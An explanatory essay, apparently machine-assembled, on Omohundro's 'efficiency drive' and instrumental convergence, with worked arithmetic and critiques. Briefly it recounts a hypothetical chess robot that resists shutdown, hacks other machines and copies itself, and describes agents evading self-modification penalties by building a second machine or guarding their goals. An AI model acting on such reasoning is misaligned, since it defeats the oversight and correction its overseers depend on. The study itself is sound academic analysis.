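# Efficiency Drives in Rational Agents: Why Expected-Utility Maximisers Improve Their Algorithms, Structure and Energy Use

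## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

An efficiency drive is the tendency of an agent with a fixed goal to achieve more of that goal with each unit of resources it uses. The idea comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, worked on software that could rewrite itself. In 2007 he argued that almost any sufficiently capable agent would improve its own algorithms, compress its data, cut its energy use and eventually redesign itself, whatever its goal and without being programmed to do so. He took the reasoning from microeconomics. It does not depend on what the agent is made of, and Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, applied it to companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria as well as to software.

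Omohundro's usual illustration is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. A chess program chooses a move by searching through the positions that could follow, looking at its own moves and the opponent's replies in turn until its time runs out. A faster search algorithm looks further ahead in the same time and so finds better moves. The robot therefore has a reason to improve its algorithm, even though its goal doesn't mention algorithms. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, pointed out that the robot has to find and install an improvement only once but benefits from it for as long as it runs. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, expected such systems to deliberate carefully before changing themselves, since a change that subtly altered the goal would also last.

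Omohundro (2008) opens with a chess robot that resists being switched off, breaks into other machines and copies itself onto them. Omohundro chose chess because it is simple and looks harmless, and he thought almost any simple goal would do in its place, except for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off. He gave most of his attention to the robot's more alarming conduct. Efficiency is less alarming, because an agent can become more efficient while doing the same tasks with the same resources, without taking anything from anyone.

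### Expected utility

The robot should not accept every improvement on offer, and to see which ones it should accept one needs the rule by which it chooses. A utility function gives each possible future a number, higher for futures that are better by the agent's own goal. In Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the example is a chess program whose utility is the total number of games it wins. The agent also has beliefs, which take the form of probabilities. To get the expected utility of an action *a*, it multiplies the utility U of each possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

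EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that takes the action for which this sum is highest.

Suppose the robot has ten hours left to run, plays one game an hour and wins half its games. If it plays on, it can expect 5 wins. It could instead spend the first two hours rewriting its search algorithm. The rewrite has a 60 per cent chance of working, in which case the robot wins 80 per cent of its remaining games; if the rewrite fails, the robot still wins half. With eight games left, the expected number of wins is 0.6 × 6.4 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.44, which is more than 5, so the robot should rewrite its algorithm.

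With four hours left, the same rewrite at the same odds is a mistake. Playing on gives 2 expected wins and rewriting gives 1.36, because the rewrite leaves only two games to make up for the lost time. The two options are equal with a little over seven and a half hours left. So the chess robot has a reason to improve itself only when the improvement is expected to add more wins than the robot gives up by not playing, and a perfectly rational robot may leave a known improvement undone.

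No real agent can do this sum for everything it might do. Omohundro's chapter *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), published in a Springer volume, estimated that a straightforward calculation takes a number of computational steps that grows as N × S^N × A^N, where S is the number of possible sensations, A the number of possible actions and N the number of time steps to plan for. Ten of each gives about 10^21 computational steps. Any practical agent therefore has to approximate, and the quality of the approximation depends on how much of its resources it can devote to computing.

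### Resources, and why more of them cannot hurt

A resource is anything scarce that the agent's activities compete for. Omohundro traced all resources back to four physical ones: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do useful work. Computing uses all four, and so does building or moving anything. A unit of any of them can serve only one activity at a time, and an agent cannot recover time or free energy once it has used them. But it can often trade one resource for another. A machine that moves more slowly takes more time but wastes less energy as heat. A program that stores its results uses more space but saves the time needed to compute them again.

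On this view rational agents are, in Omohundro's phrase, "devices for converting resources into expected utility". The conversion has a simple mathematical property. Write V(R) for the highest expected utility an agent can reach with a stock of resources R. Give the agent more. Every plan that it could carry out before, it can still carry out, by following the old plan and leaving the surplus unused. The best plan available from the larger stock must therefore be at least as good as the best plan available from the smaller one:

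V(R + extra) ≥ V(R)

The proof shows that an agent's expected utility with more resources is at least as great as with fewer, so the two may be equal. For example, a robot whose goal is to beat one beginner in a single game gains almost nothing from a second computer. The proof also assumes that the agent can leave extra resources unused without any loss. This can fail, because someone may have to cool or guard the spare hardware, and a visible hoard may attract thieves. When the assumption holds, extra resources do not make the agent worse off, and they usually make it better off if its goal always has room for more, such as winning as many games as possible.

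A robot can gain resources by becoming more efficient. If it learns to play equally well with half its memory, it frees the other half, as if someone had given it that much extra memory, minus the resources it used to learn how.

### What "drive" means

Omohundro called this tendency a drive, along with several other tendencies, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He meant this in an economic sense. An agent can act against a drive, but it loses something by its own measure, so it will follow the drive unless its goal gives it a specific reason not to. If the robot's utility function subtracted ten wins for every change to its code, that penalty would outweigh the 0.44 of a win that the rewrite offers.

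Omohundro thinks such counterweights are easy to get wrong. If the robot is penalised for changing its own source code, it can still build a second machine with the better algorithm, or run the better algorithm as data on top of the old program. A designer may therefore believe that the drive has been "explicitly counteracted" when it has not.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) accepted the idea but objected to the word "drive". He granted that the word is short and evocative, but thought it suggests the wrong mechanism. People feel hunger or lust as a pull, which willpower may sometimes resist, and the argument doesn't require an artificial agent to feel anything like that. Bostrom's counterexample is filling out a tax return, which is useful to people with very different aims because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most of those aims. Yet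 nobody would say that a typical human has a drive to fill out tax returns.

Omohundro invited the complaint by describing his drives as analogous to human ones. In Omohundro (2007), *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, he told his audience that an AI would "feel a tremendous pressure to self-improve". But the objection doesn't refute the argument, because the chess robot's drive consists only of comparing 5.44 with 5. The tax return is in one respect the better model, because it shows how much the drive depends on circumstances. People file because there are penalties, and without the penalties they would lose that reason. Likewise, the robot has no reason to rewrite its algorithm when it has four hours left.

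Bostrom's term is "instrumental convergence". An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Such goals converge when agents with widely different final goals all have reason to pursue them.

### How the claim developed

Omohundro presented the argument at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on 9 September 2007, and posted the paper behind the talk a month later. In the abstract of that paper, Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, named four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Under efficiency he listed these kinds:

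- algorithm optimisation, which means getting the same answers with less computing;
- data compression;
- atomically precise physical structures, in which the position of every atom is part of the design;
- reversible computation, in which the inputs can always be recovered from the current state, so that no information is erased;
- adiabatic physical action, which means moving slowly enough that little energy turns into heat;
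- the virtualisation of the physical, or doing in simulation what would otherwise take material objects.

Omohundro added that the efficiency drive also governs which memories, theorems, language and logic a system uses. A program with access to its own code could attempt the first two on an ordinary computer, but atomically precise structures require a manufacturing technology that he described as a future development.

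Omohundro's vocabulary took some time to settle. At Stanford, on 24 October 2007, he used the word "drive" only for self-preservation and resource acquisition. He treated efficiency as an engineering question, such as how a system should divide a fixed amount of memory among its programs. His answer, the resource balance principle, is that each resource should have the same marginal value in every part of the system. *The Basic AI Drives*, posted that November and published in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, restored efficient use of resources to the list of drives. It also begins with a drive to self-improvement, which includes systems modelling their own operation. In the 2012 chapter Omohundro derived self-improvement from efficiency, because using resources better often requires a change of structure. A year later he gave self-improvement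 its own heading, in an excerpt from the preprint of "Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good". That article was published in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014, as PsyPost's *Autonomous machines* (2014) reported. Although the headings changed, in every version an agent changes itself because doing so yields more utility from the resources it has.

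Bostrom's 2012 paper calls its counterpart to the efficiency drive "technological perfection". At its simplest, this means seeking "more efficient ways of transforming some given set of inputs into valued outputs". For example, a software agent values algorithms that run faster on its hardware. Bostrom weighs such benefits against the costs of obtaining the new technology, learning to use it and integrating it with the technology the agent already has. Omohundro also mentioned costs, but his rhetoric stressed efficiency. He wrote in 2013 that systems would try to make every joule, every atom and every moment count. The two accounts agree if "count" means that no joule goes where another use would serve the goal better. The arithmetic in the ten-hour robot example weighs against the stronger reading, that the agent will keep improving until it reaches the limits of physics.

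In 2016 Omohundro welcomed Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares's formal model of the drives as a good start on the rigorous science he thought the subject needed. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib disputes the inference that an AI that could improve itself would do so. He argues that such an AI has reason in principle to fear more capable systems, including any that its own self-improvement produces.

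### Efficiency and its namesakes

In this report, "efficiency", unqualified, means resource efficiency, which is how much an agent achieves its goals per unit of resource. It is always relative to somebody's goals. Bostrom gives the example of the mechanised loom, which made textile production more economically efficient. The loom was no improvement by the goals of the Luddite handloom weavers, who may have had good reason to oppose it because it threatened to make their skills worthless.

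Three other ideas are easy to confuse with this one. Speed is how little time an algorithm takes. In economics, an arrangement is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Software is Pareto efficient if improving it on one measure, such as running time, would make it worse on another, such as size. Instrumental efficiency, a notion from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns an agent's choices. An agent has it if no observer can point to an action that would serve its goal better than the one it takes.

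The chess robot can show how these differ. In this example, whose figures are invented, the robot has 100 units of memory and chooses among four modules for playing endgames. Any memory the module doesn't use goes to the rest of the program, which handles the opening and the middle of the game.

| Endgame module | Memory used | Time per move | Wins in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 5 units | 10 seconds | 50 |
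| Search plus stored answers to common positions | 20 units | 1 second | 60 |
| Badly written version of the same | 30 units | 2 seconds | 55 |
| Complete table of answers | 95 units | 0.01 second | 45 |

The complete table is by far the fastest module, but it gives the fewest wins because it leaves the rest of the program almost no memory. In his Stanford lecture, Omohundro used such a table, which requires "huge amounts of space but very low amounts of time", to mark one end of the trade-off between a program's size and its running time. The table and pure search, at the other end, are both Pareto-efficient, since neither can be made smaller without becoming slower. The module listed above the badly written one is both smaller and faster, so the badly written one is not Pareto-efficient, but it still wins more games than either extreme. Every robot has the same 100 units, so the robot with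 search plus stored answers, which wins the most games, gets the most from each unit.

The robot with the complete table is instrumentally efficient in the endgame of its last game. Its table holds the best move for every position that can arise, and no time remains to rearrange its memory, so no onlooker could name a better action. Yet it uses 95 units of memory on a job that 20 would have done nearly as well. The robot that combines search with stored answers makes the best use of its memory that any of the four designs allows, but it is not instrumentally efficient, because a stronger program could point out better moves in its middle game.

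Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an article on an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, also separates these ideas. It assumes instrumental efficiency, so a strategy does not count as convergent if another would bring about more of the goal. It lists "think efficiently" and "think fast" as separate strategies. Thinking efficiently means reaching a conclusion with the least use of free energy or any other resource the agent could have used elsewhere. Thinking fast means reaching it in the least time, which helps when a plan yields more the earlier it starts.

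## The argument for efficiency, premise by premise

The chess robot gains by rewriting its search algorithm when it has ten hours left, and loses by it when it has four. Both results follow from one argument, which has five premises:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.
2. More output serves its goal. Output here means whatever the goal counts, such as games won or paperclips made.
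3. Producing output takes scarce resources.
4. The agent can change how it uses those resources.
5. An improvement costs something once and pays for as long as the agent uses it.

The conclusion is that the agent makes every improvement whose expected return exceeds what the agent gives up to make it, including whatever else it could have done instead. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with a flight to San Francisco. Buying a $20,000 ticket is better for the traveller than staying at home, but worse than buying a $400 ticket from another seller. Similarly, an improvement can be better than doing nothing and still be a mistake if another would achieve as much with fewer resources.

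None of the premises depends on what the output is, so defenders of the argument expect it to hold for nearly any goal. Arbital's article describes hypothetical explorers on a distant planet who find giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The explorers could tell that someone had built the structure even if they didn't know what it was for. The best way to carry energy is probably much the same whether the builders wanted diamonds or paperclips.

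### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent has N units of compute left, each unit produces one unit of output, and utility is proportional to output. An improvement would cost K units of compute and raise the output of each remaining unit by a fraction g, so that g = 0.1 is a gain of 10 per cent. If the agent carries on as it is, it produces N. If it makes the improvement, it has N − K units left, and each produces 1 + g. The improvement pays when

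(N − K) × (1 + g) > N

which is the same as

K < N × g / (1 + g)

The agent should therefore use at most one eleventh of its remaining compute to gain 10 per cent in efficiency, and at most half to double its output per unit of compute. No gain, however large, justifies using all of it.

If the improvement has a probability *p* of working, *pg* replaces *g*. The chess robot's rewrite has a 0.6 probability of working and would raise its wins from 50 to 80 per cent of games, a gain of 0.6, so *pg* is 0.36. With ten hours left, the robot should spend at most 2.65 hours on the rewrite, which takes two. With four hours left, the limit is 1.06 hours, so the rewrite would take too long.

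Now give the agent a series of possible improvements. Each raises output per unit by 10 per cent, but they get harder to find, and cost 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 units of compute. An agent with 1,000 units left faces these totals:

| Improvements made | Compute spent on them | Compute left | Output per unit | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1,000.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 990 | 1.100 | 1,089.0 |
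| 2 | 30 | 970 | 1.210 | 1,173.7 |
| 3 | 70 | 930 | 1.331 | 1,237.8 |
| 4 | 150 | 850 | 1.464 | 1,244.5 |
| 5 | 310 | 690 | 1.611 | 1,111.3 |

The agent makes four improvements, which raise its output from 1,000 units to about 1,245. The fourth is barely worthwhile, since it takes 80 units of compute and adds fewer than seven units of output. A fifth would improve the algorithm further but reduce output by 133 units.

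An agent with 100 units left makes no improvements. Even the one that uses the fewest units would leave it with 90, producing 1.1 each, or 99 in total. This agent has the same goal as the first and reasons just as well, but an observer could easily conclude that it had no efficiency drive.

The rule also favours improving early, because each unit of compute that the agent spends on ordinary work before making a worthwhile improvement would have produced 1 + g afterwards. Omohundro inferred that autonomous systems would work rapidly to improve their use of resources. This holds for improvements that pass the test, and only if they would not take fewer resources to make later. An agent that expects somebody else to publish a better algorithm next week may do well to wait.

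An agent that evaluates improvements one at a time can reject some that are worth making. Suppose it has 1,000 units of resources, and an improvement uses 100 of them to raise efficiency by 10 per cent, but makes possible another that uses 5 units and raises efficiency by a further 50 per cent. The first is not worth making on its own, because the remaining 900 units do only as much as 990 did before (900 × 1.1). After both, the remaining 895 units do as much as about 1,477 did before (895 × 1.65). So the agent has to look ahead, and searching for improvements also uses resources.

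### Goals that the agent can fully meet

Bostrom argued in 2012 that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might still pursue resources without limit, even though the premise that more output serves the goal seems to fail for it. The agent can never be quite certain that it has made 32 paperclips that meet every specification, so it can use spare resources to check them repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as doing so has no downside for it and no other action has a higher expected utility.

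Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and that each check independently finds and corrects nine faults in ten. After ten checks, the chance of a remaining fault is one in a trillion, and an eleventh check would still reduce it.

Such an agent's output is checks, and the break-even rule applies to them as it did to paperclips. When the result of an improvement is certain, the rule holds as long as more output is even slightly better. An agent with enough compute for 1,000 checks would therefore make the same four improvements as before and carry out 1,244 checks.

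But almost nothing depends on them. If the agent loses even a billionth of its goal's value with each check, it stops after the seventh. A minute risk that a new checking program will damage the paperclips is also enough to deter the agent from improving the program. Bostrom's reply holds under his assumption that resources have no relevant cost to the agent, but it gives the agent little reason to become more efficient.

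A limited goal can even strengthen the case for efficiency. According to Arbital's article, an agent that loses utility for its side effects and can finish its task in a bounded region with bounded effort can be expected to acquire only the minimum it needs. An agent that loses utility for each joule it uses has a direct reason to make its 32 paperclips with fewer joules, though it would not use more joules finding a better method than the method would save.

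Deadlines limit improvement in a similar way. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for the agent to enhance its own thinking or develop advanced technology first, since you would only wait longer for your milk. The break-even rule gives the same result but allows small improvements. If a better route would make the agent 10 per cent faster, cutting a 22-minute trip to 20 minutes, the agent should spend up to two minutes looking at a map to find it.

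### Goals that value using resources up

An agent that wants to burn as much oil as possible has no use for an engine that does the same work with half the oil. But it has limited time and limited steel for furnaces, so it gains from a furnace that burns more oil per hour and needs less steel to build. The argument for efficiency still applies to every resource except oil. It would apply to none of them only if the agent's goal valued using up every resource it has, or penalised improvement itself.

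More ordinary goals can also rule out particular improvements. Arbital gives the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors. Gallow considers an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and may prefer not to pause, even if pausing would lead to more digits in the end. That agent values the activity as well as the result, so the number of digits it calculates is a poor measure of its utility.

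### Short lives and discounted futures

An improvement benefits the agent only for as long as the agent uses it. Suppose an improvement raises output per unit of compute by 10 per cent, and the agent will use it for 50 units of compute before something better replaces it. The improvement adds as much output as five more units of compute would have produced, so it is not worth making if developing it takes ten.

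Steep discounting has much the same effect as a short life. Take an agent that will run for ever but gives the output of each period a fraction δ of the weight of the period before. If it stops work for K periods to make an improvement, its output resumes K periods later and is larger by the factor 1 + g from then on. Stopping pays when

δ^K × (1 + g) > 1

With a 10 per cent gain and δ = 0.99, an improvement is worth making only if K is less than about 9.5 periods. If the improvements in the table took 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 periods, this agent would make none of them, even though it has unlimited time. With δ = 0.999, the limit is about 95 periods, and the agent would make the first four.

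This can apply to a patient agent too. A 1 per cent chance in each period of being permanently switched off gives the same formula as δ = 0.99. So does a 1 per cent chance in each period that its goal will be replaced, if its later work would then do nothing for its present goal. Omohundro and Bostrom both expected agents to guard against such changes. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, agents may have less reason to make improvements whose benefits take a long time to arrive.

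However, discounting does not make an agent stop investing as time goes on. Bostrom argued that an agent that discounts exponentially would not eventually stop sending out spacecraft to gather resources just because resources gained in the far future count for almost nothing today. The resources spent on launching a spacecraft in 100 million years are discounted by the same factor as the benefit. Discounting penalises only the delay between spending resources and benefiting from them.

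### Free resources and fixed designs

Suppose the chess robot runs on mains electricity, pays nothing for it and never reaches the circuit's limit. An extra joule would not win it any more games, so the shadow price of electricity is zero. A redesign that halved its power consumption would be worth nothing to it, and it should use more electricity whenever that saves time. The argument predicts efficiency only in the resources that limit what the agent can do.

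When resources are cheap, an agent may also do better to acquire more of them than to use them more efficiently. Bostrom expected the price of resources to fall steeply as technology matures. An agent able to build one self-reproducing spacecraft could gradually settle a large part of the observable universe for the cost of building and launching it. If 10 per cent more matter costs less than a design that uses matter 10 per cent more efficiently, the agent should get the matter.

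Yet a larger stock makes improvements more valuable, because the most that an agent should spend on a given gain rises in proportion to N. If the agent with 100 units of compute uses few resources to acquire another 900, it goes from making no improvements to making four. Acquisition can also serve efficiency directly. In Bostrom's example, an agent that cares only about its home planet still has reason to gather resources elsewhere, because it can use them to build computers that work out better ways of using the planet.

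The agent must also be able to change how it uses its resources, and usually it must know that it can. Arbital's article says that a program won't see extra computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that the extra power helps it achieve more. The article adds that even without this understanding, if programmers add computing power and the program's results improve, training may reinforce whatever behaviour went with the change. A program with neither this understanding nor such a training history may stay inefficient, however much it would gain by improving.

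### Why an agent without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped

Bostrom thought that a superintelligent "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals, would generally have reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world. He also listed reasons why it might not develop a particular one:

- It foresees no use for the technology.
- Development would cost too much for what it returned, perhaps because the agent discounts the future very steeply.
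- One of the agent's final values forbids that line of development.
- The agent isn't certain that it will remain stable, and the technology could weaken it from within or make a collapse more destructive.
- The agent has made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, and the commitment still holds even though development would now be convenient.

The break-even rule already covers technologies that have no use or take too many resources to develop. The risk to stability is a further drawback, which isn't measured in units of compute. Bostrom's example is a world government that avoids technologies which would help rebels or make weapons of mass destruction easy to produce, even if they had some good uses. Efficiency often brings this risk, because a method that makes something easier to produce does so for everyone who learns it. Bostrom added that some present reasons for developing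 technology, such as arms races, would not apply to a singleton. So an agent without rivals may have reason to improve less than one that must keep ahead of others.

### A formal model of the drives

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to give Omohundro's argument a mathematical basis. Their model is a universe of separate regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. These actions may change the regions' states, and they determine what resources the agent has for the next step. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it chooses the best sequence of actions that its resources allow.

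Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, which contains a quarry. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in a region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. If the new resources from the quarry let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the quarry.

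Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without the quarry's resources. Any strategy that leaves the quarry alone gets at most u from those regions. A strategy that exploits the quarry can get more than u from them, and the agent loses no utility by changing the quarry. So no strategy that leaves the quarry alone is optimal.

The same proof works if the agent cares a little about the quarry, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose at the quarry. A weaker theorem covers a cheap lunch that uses only resources the agent would otherwise leave idle. In that case at least one optimal strategy exploits the quarry, even if the agent has no use for the proceeds.

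These theorems are about acquiring resources. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) put better use of current resources and the acquisition of more under a single incentive, "better hardware", but a proof about acquiring resources isn't a proof about using them better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat technology as a special kind of resource, and only an agent that has it can take the actions that turn one resource into another. On this reading, learning a better technique is a form of acquisition, and the theorem can apply to it.

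It applies only when the technique is a "cheap lunch", and most improvements aren't. The agent in the table spends 80 units of compute on its fourth improvement and never gets them back. The definition is stricter than the original illustration of building solar panels, which use energy at first and repay it later. An agent in the model would still make an improvement that permanently used up resources if the best available strategy included it. The break-even rule determines whether it does by comparing the resources the improvement uses with those it returns.

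Two other features of the model remove reasons for the agent to be efficient. Utility depends only on the final state, so finishing sooner has no value in itself. The agent also uses no resources to find its best strategy, so it has no reason to want a faster planning algorithm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real agents can't plan this way. They suggest that a model of agents with limited computing ability might reveal further incentives, such as to acquire computing power or become more rational.

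Their worked example, the Bit Universe, has the same limits. Each region is a row of cells that hold 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can "burn" a cell that holds 0 or 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell to X. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If the agent is indifferent to one region and the other regions have enough 0s for it to change, it burns every cell in that region, or all but one.

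In this universe, burning one cell always allows one change, and no discovery can make it allow two. The agent can still choose carefully which cell to burn. Suppose it wants to change an important 0 to a 1 and can burn either a less important 1 or another 0. It burns the 0, even if that cell is in a region that counts for more than the region with the 1, because the 1 is already contributing to its utility. So the agent allocates its resources without waste, but it never gets better at using them.

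### What critics of instrumental convergence dispute

Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom had joined: that having better technology would be valuable for an agent, and that pursuing it would be rational. Gallow writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. This is a good objection to inferring that an agent will develop a better algorithm because it could use one. The objection doesn't apply to the break-even rule, which already accounts for what the agent gives up to pursue an improvement.

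His broader challenge is to the premise that more output serves the goal. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are completely unknown. He represents this ignorance by assigning each possible world a random number for how strongly Sia desires it. The numbers are independent of one another, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as rewriting an algorithm or leaving it alone.

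With three or more options, some biases appear. The expected utility of an act is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and an average of many random numbers tends to lie closer to the middle than a single random number does. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

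√(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.5 for one with four equally likely outcomes.

Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several stages, one towards keeping one's present desires and one towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds none towards self-improvement, technology or resources. The preference for certainty even counts slightly against enhancing one's technology or thinking if the results are hard to predict.

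The result depends on drawing the value of each world separately. With that method, an agent that strongly desires a world with 1,000 paperclips is no more likely than any other to desire a world with 1,001. Hardly any goal drawn this way is about the quantity of something, so most give the agent no output to increase. Gallow's proof shows that the efficiency argument can't start from complete ignorance of the goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also uses randomly generated utility functions to represent ignorance. It calls an instrumental goal convergent if an agent with such a function is likely to choose one branch of a decision tree over another.

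Arbital's article samples goals differently, taking all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long and keeping those that could work as utility functions. It calls a strategy convergent if the strategy seems to serve at least 90 per cent of these goals. Simple goals, such as counting paperclips, make up a larger share of this sample because the programs are short, and this suits the efficiency argument much better. But the article contains no calculation of the percentage, only a judgement made "in an intuitive sense".

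Neither sample has much to do with how people build machines. Gallow grants that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to perform that task, but sets the point aside. The premise that more output serves an agent's goal is probably safer for an agent built to produce something than for one whose goal is drawn at random.

Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* discusses promotionalism about instrumental reasons, the view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin argues that if promoting a goal means making it more likely, the claim is incomplete until one says what the action is compared with.

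Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but often not compared with acquiring moderate amounts. Sharadin's example is buying a stick of gum at the corner store, which is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. A million dollars would hinder someone who wants to belong to the middle class.

Open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, seem to support convergence better. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown most goals to be of this kind. Even when a goal is open-ended, pursuing vast resources may be no more useful than pursuing moderate ones. Vast resources may be more useful to have, but pursuing them is harder and can fail in more damaging ways.

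The break-even rule already makes the comparison Sharadin asks for, between spending K units on an improvement and carrying on as before, and the result depends on K, g and N. His criticism does count against the looser claim that any improvement in efficiency promotes almost any goal. In the table, the fourth improvement promotes the agent's goal compared with stopping at three, but the fifth does not promote it compared with stopping at four.

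Sharadin also considers a different account of promotion, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. On this account, someone with a million dollars who gains another dollar is no closer to having gum. Similarly, adopting a faster method of counting sand does not promote the goal of counting it, because the method itself counts no grains. This seems too narrow a way to judge an investment. The faster method does bring the world closer to a complete count if we consider everything that results, including the extra grains the agent goes on to count.

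Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, builds on Gallow's distinction by asking how far agents would pursue things that may help them achieve a wide range of goals. Agents may be likely to pursue such things, but Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for instrumental convergence do not establish the much stronger claim that agents would pursue them so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. He writes that he would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

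Such scruples give an agent less reason to avoid becoming more efficient, since it can do so without making anyone else worse off. Having several goals may even make an improvement more valuable, because the compute it saves can go to any of them. The argument for efficiency also has a weaker conclusion than the one Thorstad attacks, namely that agents will keep improving only while a further improvement is worth the resources it takes.

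Thorstad mentions a doubt about the premise that the agent maximises expected utility, but does not pursue it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a related objection, that convergence scenarios treat an intelligent agent as a single optimiser whose one overriding goal determines everything else it pursues. It argues that a plurality of values keeps intelligence adaptive and robust in an unpredictable world, and that a superintelligence would not eliminate this plurality.

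An agent with many values still maximises expected utility if it trades them off consistently, because a utility function can give weight to many things. The premise fails if the agent favours different values at different times, with no stable rate of exchange between them. Such an agent might spend resources on an improvement on Monday and undo it on Tuesday. Omohundro answered that an agent loses resources by behaving like this and so has reason to become more consistent.

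## Whether avoiding waste makes an agent rational

The argument for efficiency assumes an agent that already maximises expected utility. Omohundro also argued the converse, that an agent which keeps removing its own waste will become an expected-utility maximiser, whatever it was at the start. If he is right, the argument for efficiency covers many more systems, such as neural networks and theorem-provers that nobody designed to maximise anything.

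In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed axioms they thought a rational agent's preferences should satisfy, and proved that an agent satisfying them acts as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro saw that an AI with a complicated history might not obey such axioms, so he tried to show what it would lose by breaking them. He defined a vulnerability as something that "burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective". His theorem is that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. Since an agent that can change itself has reason to remove any vulnerability it finds, Omohundro concluded that self-improvement makes systems converge on the design von Neumann's work describes.

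### A loop of preferences

Omohundro's simplest case is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose each trip costs $5 and the agent always thinks the move is worth more than that. If it starts in Palo Alto with $300, it will be back there with $285 after three trips and with no money after sixty.

No utility function fits this agent. If U is the value in dollars of being in each city, all three trips are worth the fare only if

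U(San Francisco) − U(Palo Alto) > 5

U(Berkeley) − U(San Francisco) > 5

U(Palo Alto) − U(Berkeley) > 5

Each city appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left-hand sides add up to 0. The right-hand sides add up to 15, so the three inequalities cannot all be true. An agent with a utility function therefore finds at least one of the three trips not worth $5 and stops before completing the loop.

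If a trader collects the $5 each time, the loop is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that together leave it poorer with nothing in return.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts but that together are certain to lose it money. Suppose an agent gives the chess robot a 60 per cent chance of winning tomorrow's game and mistakenly also gives it a 60 per cent chance of not winning. A bookmaker offers two tickets at $59 each. One pays $100 if the robot wins, and the other pays $100 if it doesn't. The agent thinks each ticket is worth $60, so it buys both for $118. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses $18.

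If the agent had put both chances at 40 per cent, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from it instead. The agent would have sold them for $41 each, collected $82 and paid out $100. The bookmaker can't guarantee a profit with such a pair of bets when the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

Smith's *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (2008) summarised another part of Omohundro's proof, which concerns gambles with known odds. Suppose a fair coin toss gives the agent an object it values at $100 on heads and one it values at nothing on tails, and the agent values this gamble at $60 instead of $50. A bookmaker sells it the gamble for $60, tosses the coin and buys back the object at the agent's valuation. The bookmaker loses $40 on heads and gains $60 on tails, for an average gain of $10.

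This loss is less certain than the loss on the two tickets. In a single round the agent has an even chance of making a profit. Over a hundred rounds that chance falls below 2 per cent, and Smith relied on such repetition to make the loss almost certain. An agent that will face the gamble only once can deny that an average loss is a loss, so the proof also needs a reason why the agent should care about averages.

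### Looking for faults in advance

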